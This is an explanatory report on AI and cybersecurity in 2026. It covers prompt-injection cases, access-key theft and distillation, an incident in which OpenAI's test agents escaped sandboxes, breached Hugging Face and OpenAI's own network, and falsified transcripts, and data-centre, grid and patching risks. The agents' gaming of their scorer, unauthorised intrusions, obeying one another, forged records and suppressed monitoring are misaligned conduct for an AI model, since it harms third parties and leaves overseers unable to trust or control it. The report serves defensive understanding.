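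Attackers can also spread malicious files through model-hosting sites. On Hugging Face, the best-known one, anyone can publish models and datasets for others to download. Some model files can contain programs that run as soon as someone opens them, and security researchers have repeatedly found malicious files of this kind on the site. Newer file formats remove this danger by storing only numbers, but they don't prevent backdoors in a model's weights, because those backdoors also consist only of numbers.

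### Customer accounts and access keys

An access key is a long password that a program uses to send requests to a model. Whoever has the key can use the model at the owner's expense and in the owner's name, or sell the access.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has described how an attacker obtained one of its access keys. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents from a personal cloud server, using a control panel that AI had largely written. A flaw in the panel silently turned off its login check. The attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

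METR was slow to notice the theft because its own tests use models heavily and the developer had given it the credits for free, so no large bill arrived. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, $600,000 would pay for about 3,600 attempts to take over a network. But the stolen key worked only for public models, which have safeguards against such use.

Keys to unreleased models, or to models without safeguards, would be worth much more, and METR also has some of those. In May 2026 hackers used AI agents to probe its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving them access. At about the same time, a bug exposed some sensitive test results to anyone who knew how to exploit it. An outside researcher found and reported the bug, and METR's records suggest that the attackers missed it. METR had been warned that the hackers seemed to want money and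 might be after frontier models, but their aim is unconfirmed.

A rival can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights by collecting a huge number of its answers through ordinary accounts and training its own model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation is based on Anthropic's own records. A model trained this way would probably be worse than the original, but the rival would have complete control over it.

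### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file, and the AI agent reading it follows them as if they came from its user. Brave demonstrated such an attack on Perplexity's AI browser. The weakness is hard to remove because the user's request and the page are both in ordinary language, and the model receives them as one stream of text without a reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully fix the problem.

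Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, points out that an attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private information, and can send information out. An assistant that reads incoming e-mail and can search the company's files is much safer if it cannot send messages or open web addresses. But it is also less useful, so companies are tempted to allow all three.

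Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters to catch them, but an attacker can keep trying. If the defences stop 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, and a company might notice the first few dozen. But an attacker can instead send one e-mail to each of 100 companies, so that no single company sees a pattern.

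Many of the best-known cases are demonstrations. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. A month later, an attacker inserted instructions to delete users' files and cloud data into Amazon's AI coding assistant. Amazon distributed the tampered version before anyone noticed. The attack failed because of a mistake in the attacker's code, and Amazon said no customers had lost anything.

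The damage depends on what the agent can do. If it can only read a calendar, an attacker learns about some meetings. But if it can pay invoices or change settings at a water company, a sentence hidden in a supplier's e-mail could cause the kind of harm that used to require breaking into computer systems.

In the World Economic Forum's survey, the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% reviewed the tools periodically, 24% checked them only once, and about a third had no process. The share of respondents who named data leaks through generative AI as their main concern about the technology rose from 22% for 2025 to 34% for 2026, while the share who named attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%.

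The rise in checking is probably real, but organisations were reporting their own habits, and a check could mean anything from a short questionnaire to weeks of testing. A single check is especially weak for an agent, because the supplier may replace the underlying model a month later and an attacker can write a malicious web page at any time.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

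Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages for other agents in a shared service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198.

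Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents coordinated the work and assigned tasks to others. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to the research model.

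Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. They held back because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the code, so they began to investigate that program. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find information about it. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used those credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to get into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part.

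The agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. In its technical report, OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. None of this improved their scores. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how an agent had got the code, so the agents could have passed with the code they already had.

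Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. A tampered copy of a popular model could have reached thousands of other organisations. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

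The two accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring program. Their explanation fits the attack better, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Either way, the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

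Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly took part. Agents also tended to accept goals from one another. When one hesitated to run unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instructions came from other agents instead of a human attacker.

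### Inside OpenAI's own network

Agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems. On 9 July, one agent began trying to replace a trusted piece of software in the company's internal store with a version the agent controlled. It succeeded, and test computers could have installed the altered version automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

On 19 July agents escaped from their sandbox and gained administrator control of a cluster, a group of linked computers, that OpenAI used for research. In a separate test that day, agents based on another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to gain administrator access again, then changed the company's cloud set-up, which could have opened part of its research systems to the internet. Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* reports that the agents targeted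 the automated systems that evaluated them. OpenAI said that neither the records those systems reviewed nor customers' data were affected.

OpenAI stopped the tests after a security alert on 19 July, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there had been earlier signs. Agents had first left notes for one another during training in May, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. When the agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and accidentally erased the message board. The people in charge of the response did not understand what the board had been for, and testing resumed on 7 July.

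OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. Nobody had tampered with the training data, but flaws in the training environment had a similar effect, teaching the model habits that its developer didn't want.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is good evidence of how the agents behaved, because they read the agents' messages and reasoning directly. But they had only six days on site, and AI agents did much of the reading for them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. Their remit excluded the events of 19 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in, so information about these comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

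The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained output that did not match the command the agent appeared to have run. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. But a careful forgery would be harder to find, which is a problem for any company that relies on such records to reconstruct an attack.

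### An attacker that starts on the inside

Companies usually put their strongest defences between their own network and the outside world. OpenAI's agents started inside the network, with computing power, software tools and connections that OpenAI had given them. Hundreds of agents could work at once, and they shared each discovery within hours. Stopping an agent is not enough to undo a break-in, because agents in a later test used key material that the earlier agents had stolen.

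Unlike the victim of an ordinary attack, OpenAI could stop the agents, shut down the research model and lock away the weights once it understood what was happening. It could not have done so if someone had already stolen a copy.

The tests were unusually risky because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had removed some of their safeguards. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. That is some reassurance about customers' agents, but similar incidents have happened elsewhere. OpenAI says that in an AISI test that began on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond what the test allowed in 19 cases, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all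 the major AI companies.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends. Stronger security might have kept these agents in their sandboxes, but they would still have tried to escape. A well-aligned agent would have reported that its task was impossible and stopped.

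Criminals could also set up such a group of agents on purpose. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon, and a criminal's agents could attack someone just by following instructions.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance" by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has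 identified.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI disputes the allegations, but its own timeline gives them some support, since its staff had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack.

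## How exposed are the data centres, chips and power that AI runs on?

In 2025 and 2026 researchers found serious flaws in many of the systems that keep an AI data centre running, from the software that shares its chips to its cooling equipment. Some could let attackers steal models, and others could help them shut down a site. But no operator appears to have publicly confirmed a cyber attack that shut down an AI data centre. The largest disturbances on record were accidents. In July 2026, for example, data centres in Virginia abruptly stopped drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) from the grid after a power line failed.

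### What an attacker could reach

An AI data centre holds thousands of servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculations. An attacker could do different kinds of harm depending on which system they controlled:

| System | Theft | Sabotage | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and the software that shares them | Other customers' data and models | Altered data or results | Usually one server at a time |
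| Management computers inside servers | Anything on the server | Hidden changes that survive a reinstallation | Thousands of servers, possibly for weeks |
| Network | Unencrypted data | Slow or failed training runs | Whole groups of servers |
| Cooling and building controls | Little, except by unlocking doors | Overheated or worn equipment | A hall or a whole site, within minutes |
| Power connection and backup | None | Damaged electrical equipment | A whole site |

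Cloud companies often run several customers' work on the same server and rely on software to keep it separate. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which many cloud companies use for this. A customer could take over the whole server with three lines of code. Wiz found the flaw in 37% of cloud environments and warned that it exposed the data and models of other customers on the same hardware, according to The Hacker News (2025). Nvidia has issued a patch.

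GPU memory also has a physical weakness called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading the same rows of memory can change data in neighbouring rows. One customer might use this to corrupt another's model without access to the model itself. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the effect on an Nvidia GPU, where changing a single bit could ruin an image-recognition model's accuracy. *GPUBreach* (2026) used such faults to gain higher privileges, and *GPUThor* (2026) extended the attack to GPUs with error-correcting memory, which is meant to repair such changes. The GPUHammer attack works only if attacker and victim share a GPU, so a frontier developer that rents whole servers is much less exposed to it than a small company that rents part of one.

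Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used controller software that let an attacker skip the login. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws that June, so someone has used it in a real attack, but the victims are not public. An attacker who took over the controllers across a site could erase the servers' built-in software, and staff might then have to repair each machine by hand.

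Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so a fault in a few network switches can stall the whole job. Network equipment is also a good place for attackers to hide. In September 2025 CISA ordered federal agencies to check their Cisco firewalls because attackers had altered some of them to keep their access through restarts and updates. Many kinds of organisation use these firewalls, and no public evidence links that campaign to AI sites.

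If the cooling fails, AI servers can overheat within minutes. Chips normally shut down before they are damaged, so the failure would probably cause an outage rather than destroy hardware. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours.

That failure was an accident, but an attacker who got into the cooling controls might cause a similar one. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) says the software that manages data-centre facilities is at risk from false data and from denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system until it stops responding. In May 2025 CISA warned that flaws in the network cards that connect some of Vertiv's power and cooling equipment, which is common in data centres, could let an attacker run programs on the cards. Large data centres usually have engineers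 on duty all night who could notice the heat and take over by hand, unlike the French supermarkets where attackers switched the refrigerators to defrost.

### How much computing sits at a few sites

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon and Anthropic use in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of power for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI works partly from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

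No single site holds most of the world's AI computing. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that all the sites Epoch AI tracked together held about 26% of it in March 2026. But each developer depends on a much smaller set of sites, sometimes including a competitor's. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI.

How much losing a site affects users depends on the developer's spare capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has five equal sites and uses 70% of their capacity to answer customers and the rest for training. If one site fails, the other four still have 80% of the original capacity, so the developer can pause training and answer everyone. If customers already take 90%, the four sites are 10 percentage points short, and about 11% of requests (10/90) go unanswered. The failed site also loses any training work done since the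 last saved copy, usually a few hours' worth, but a long outage could delay a new model by months.

Businesses that use the model would lose their coding assistants and customer-service agents at the same time. A hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' notes could go back to typing them if it still had enough staff, but a company that had replaced its call centre with AI agents would have no staff to take calls.

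Cloud companies divide each region into zones that should fail independently, but some faults spread between zones. In October 2025 a software fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted banks, games and messaging apps for much of a day, although the buildings and their power supply were fine. States also treat data centres as military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and knocked two of the Emirates region's three zones offline, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* in Tom's Hardware.

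### When data centres leave the grid all at once

An AI site needs a steady power supply, because even a dip lasting a fraction of a second can crash its servers. Most data centres therefore have batteries that take over immediately and diesel generators for longer cuts. A site as large as New Carlisle draws around 1,240 MW if we add a typical 20% for cooling and other overheads. Backing up the whole site would take more than 400 generators of 3 MW each.

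Switching to backup protects the servers but can cause problems for everyone else. When dozens of sites switch at once, power stations suddenly produce more than customers are using, and the grid's voltage and frequency rise. If they rise too far, they can damage equipment and make power stations disconnect to protect themselves. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) and PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., describe these events:

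| Date | Place | Who disconnected | Demand lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2022 | West Texas | Several industrial sites | Over 1,500 MW |
| November 2023 to January 2025 | Texas | Cryptocurrency miners, in 25 events | 100–400 MW in individual events |
| 10 July 2024 | Northern Virginia | About 60 data centres | About 1,500 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Virginia | Data centres | About 1,500 MW |
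| 22 July 2026 | Northern Virginia | Data centres | About 3,800 MW |

In the 2024 case, a faulty line caused six voltage dips, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. The grid's equipment handled all of them correctly, but many data centres are set to stay on backup power after three dips within a set time. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours, according to POWER Magazine. Grid operators had not expected this because they could not see the settings inside the data centres.

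The 2026 event began with a mechanical failure on another line. Sites drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup, which raised the voltage, and the higher voltage made sites drawing another 1,099 MW switch too. PJM's total demand fell by almost 4%. Operators cut generation and regained control within nine minutes, and the rules allow 30. Nobody lost power, but the event showed that one group of data centres switching to backup can cause another group to switch.

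The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, warns that a large enough loss could cause cascading outages within seconds. Its guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), says the danger point varies from place to place. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale for the eastern grid. The 2024 loss raised the frequency by 0.047 hertz (Hz), from 60 Hz, and power stations there only have to stay connected up to 60.5 Hz. If frequency rises in proportion to the loss, reaching that limit would take:

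1,500 MW × 0.5 ÷ 0.047 ≈ 16,000 MW

PJM serves only about 10,000 MW of large computing sites today, but it expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030 (PJM, 2026, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center Demand Grows*). The calculation also understates the risk because it ignores local voltage, which caused the second wave in July. Smaller grids have a much smaller safety margin. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has calculated that losing more than about 2,600 MW at once could push its frequency past a safe level.

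In 2024, about 60 data centres together dropped 1,500 MW of demand. New Carlisle alone could now drop most of that, and Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin could draw about 2,700 MW by 2028. Such a site would probably not switch off all its buildings at once, but a fault or an attack in a shared control system could switch them all off.

Regulators are writing rules to keep data centres connected during brief dips. PJM asked in November 2026 to impose them from January 2027 on computing sites of 50 MW or more, with at least a year for existing sites to comply. NERC's first mandatory standards for these sites are due by the end of 2026, but they won't cover staying connected. PJM expects NERC to add those requirements in 2027.

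### Could someone cause this on purpose?

Ordinary line faults have made dozens of data centres disconnect from the grid, so an attacker might be able to cause the same thing by damaging a line. An attacker might also take over the equipment that switches sites to backup power, either at one very large site or through a supplier that manages it for many. No public report describes either kind of attack on data centres. A state that already had the kind of access to power companies' control systems that Volt Typhoon sought would have more direct ways to cause an outage, though data centres could make the disturbance worse. The new rules would help if an attacker damaged a line, but not if an attacker controlled the switching equipment.

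*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer might also disturb the grid just by renting computers. GPUs training a model alternate between calculating and waiting, so their power use rises and falls. When many customers train models at different rhythms, these swings mostly cancel out. An attacker who rented enough machines could synchronise the swings.

In the researchers' simulation of a site drawing 420 MW, demand swung by 12% of its average when the jobs were well spread and by 58% when one job used all the training capacity. It swung by 29% when three large jobs happened to have similar rhythms, so an operator could struggle to tell an attack from a coincidence. Swings of 5 to 70 MW were enough to push one simulated generator's stabilising controls to their limits. The simulated grid kept oscillating but did not collapse.

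The team's only test on a live power grid was much smaller. With permission, they varied the load on part of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers. The voltage at a laboratory about a kilometre away swung by 0.2 volts, less than 0.2% of ordinary mains voltage. The effect can travel beyond the building, but nobody has shown publicly that it can damage a real grid. An attacker would also have to get around the limits cloud companies place on each customer. Alexakis and colleagues assume, but did not test, that stolen payment cards and forged identities would be enough.

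In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) studied much faster power changes on a small local grid that gets 90% of its power from sources such as solar panels. In their worst-case simulation, 1,000 synchronised GPUs made a 1 MW grid unstable. They tested individual GPUs and solar equipment in the laboratory, but only simulated the large blackouts. Alexakis and colleagues point out that a data centre's power equipment absorbs most changes this fast before they reach the wider grid.

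Data centres have already caused voltage oscillations by accident. The Virginia utility Dominion Energy recorded swings that lasted nearly two hours and traced them to data centres' backup-power equipment.

### What is public about real attacks

Most confirmed attacks on AI computing have come through software. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described criminals taking over poorly protected groups of AI servers, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. Neither case involved cooling or power equipment.

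The lack of public cases is weak evidence that these systems are safe. Operators rarely publish details of their sites, and a company that stopped an intruder in its cooling system would have little reason to announce it. NERC's guideline recommends separating office networks from control systems and planning jointly with utilities for cyber attacks, but NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to data centres when the guideline came out. Utilities usually see only a site's total power use, so they might have no way to tell whether an attacker had switched a data centre to backup power or the site had reacted normally to a voltage dip.

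## Can defenders keep up?

Defenders now find flaws much faster than they can fix them. By early November 2026, Anthropic's models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629 of them. Companies that own their code have done better. Attackers could download roughly comparable models about five months after the first defenders got them, which left little time to finish the repairs.

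### From a flaw to an installed patch

A flaw stays dangerous until several different people have done their part. Someone has to find it and check that it is real. The software's maintainers, who look after its code, then write a patch, test it and publish it, and every owner of an affected machine has to install it. An attacker only has to write an exploit before the last owner has finished. AI helps the two sides at different stages (these are rough judgements):

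| Stage | Help to defenders | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Large, and they can search before release | Large |
| Checking that it is real | Some, but people still review many reports | Small, since a failed attempt costs them little |
| Writing and testing the patch | Large for companies, smaller for volunteers | None |
| Publishing the patch | Some, through faster releases | Large, because the patch shows where the flaw was |
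| Installing it everywhere | Small so far | Large, in finding machines that lack it |

By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to install it. But an open-source patch is public, so an attacker can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

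*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model could use this gap. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, only the information public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model found a way into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time building a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including on preparation.

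To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a second flaw as well as the published fix. Nobody had reported that flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, patched on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost about as much and failed. Both browsers now release updates every week, but an attacker who needs two days would still have several days left. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This is easier for companies that don't publish their source code, but Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work out what a Windows patch changed without seeing the source.

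### Why the slowest machines matter most

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 machines with the same flaw. The first patches 950 of them in 2 days but takes 60 days to patch the other 50, which are old scanners. The second patches all 1,000 in 7 days.

First hospital: 95% × 2 + 5% × 60 = 4.9 days on average

Second hospital: 7 days on average

If attackers start using the flaw on day 11, which is the average Bridgewater reports, they will find 50 unpatched machines at the first hospital and none at the second, even though the first hospital looks faster. If the first hospital then buys an AI tool that patches the 950 easy machines in one day, its average falls to just under 4 days, but the same 50 scanners are still unpatched on day 11.

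The hospital would gain more by separating the scanners from the internet and the rest of its network. That also works for machines that will never get a patch.

### Early access for selected defenders

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The first members included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

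Within about a month, the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model's help two versions before. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the members had fixed.

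The figures for open-source software are more detailed. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The table also implies that Anthropic had yet to report about 4,100 confirmed flaws, because only 1,862 of the reports had gone through outside review. Some of those flaws may already be known or not worth fixing, but the rest are a growing list of weaknesses that attackers could find on their own.

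Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, so the true delay is longer.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the published records in September and found discrepancies. Anthropic's summary gave 421 patched flaws, while its detailed list showed 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. The security specialist Bruce Schneier also complained that Anthropic withholds the details and "just says 'trust us'" (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Publishing the details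 of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but until they are published, nobody else can check the figure of 10,000.

Between Garrity's check and November, the number of patches rose by about half, from 421 to 629, and the number of candidates rose almost as fast, from 26,153 to 37,966. The share of candidates patched stayed below 2%, and the number without a known patch grew by more than 11,000.

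OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more weight on repairs. Its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June, and people had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Another 500,000 or so were automatically classed as fixed. These totals are far larger than Anthropic's 629, but they come mostly from companies scanning their own code, which they can change the same day. OpenAI does not say how many of the findings were serious.

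OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet for open-source projects, and more than 30 have agreed to join. Experts check each finding and proposed patch before a maintainer sees it. The first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches.

Google launched its Fairwind programme on 2 September with more than 650 partners, giving governments, infrastructure operators and large technology platforms access first. Partners use a Gemini model made for security work with CodeMender, an AI agent that writes and tests fixes. Flynn (2026) writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that it can produce a checked patch in minutes instead of weeks, but Google has not said how many flaws have been found or fixed. Google runs background checks on applicants, and members may give access only to their security staff,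 according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

### How long was the defender's window?

The defender's window is the time between a frontier model gaining a cyber ability and attackers having it in open-weight models. Its length depends on which ability one measures:

| Ability | Closed model | Open-weight model | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing The Last Ones at least once | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3–4 months |
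| Building complete exploits, in Anthropic's judgement | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Almost 5 months |
| Performance on three new AISI ranges | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 months |
| Score on Epoch AI's cyber index | Leading models of early 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |

The shortest window is based on one success in ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took over the simulated company once but completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, according to *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. In a separate test with 41 flaws from Chrome's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of them.

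GLM-5.3 was a clearer turning point. Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published them in late August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models.

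Epoch AI's index suggests that GLM-5.3 was not quite as capable as Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. The Firefox attacks show that it could still do harm. There was less doubt about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by November had matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

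Five months is barely enough for one round of repairs. A flaw found on the day Glasswing started could take the full 90 days to patch and another 45 to reach most users, for a total of 135 days. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 140 days after Glasswing started. The water and power companies that joined in June had only 12 weeks before the release, and Fairwind began after the weights were public. Several respondents to GovAI's worm survey had doubted that a four-month head start would be enough.

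Defenders could get another head start like this with each new AI ability, provided that the developer limits access at first and defenders have cleared enough of the previous backlog to use it. Attar and Habib think another is unlikely and call this one "a one-time gift". That seems too strong, since AISI finds that the gap between closed and open-weight models has broadly held.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

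Pessimists argue that defenders have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Much of the internet also runs on code that volunteers and small non-profits maintain. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

Attar and Habib argue that AI adds flaws by increasing the amount of new code, even if it writes slightly safer code than people do. For example, if AI-written code had 10% fewer flaws per line but developers produced three times as much code, they would add 2.7 times as many flaws (0.9 × 3). The evidence that code output is growing rapidly comes from Bridgewater's own programmers, so it may not apply to the software that hospitals and power companies use.

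Optimists reply that a well-maintained program has a limited number of serious flaws and its owners can look for them first. Many Glasswing members now use Mythos Preview to check code before releasing it. Anthropic hopes the result will be "a permanent advantage for defenders". Optimists can also point to the NCSC's view that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn.

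An attacker often needs more than one flaw. GLM-5.3 had to combine several steps to get through Firefox's protections, and Mozilla could make the attack much harder by blocking one of those steps. Separate networks, limited account privileges and staff who watch for intruders similarly create more points at which an attack on a company can fail.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, tried to settle part of the dispute by looking at what happened after GLM-5.3's release. More than a month later, he saw little public evidence of a disaster and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been open-weight in April. The wave of attacks and disclosures in October made him nervous, but in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) he largely stands by the argument, while admitting he is not a cyber expert. Two months without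 a catastrophe is weak evidence, because attackers need time to learn to use a new model.

A better test would be to measure how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same program independently. One finds 100 serious flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is:

100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200 flaws

The teams have found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain, and the optimists' hope of patching them all looks realistic. If only 4 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 2,000, and patching the 176 the teams had found would hardly slow an attacker down. Similar AI models probably notice the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. But an attacker who used one of those models would probably overlook the flaws that the teams missed.

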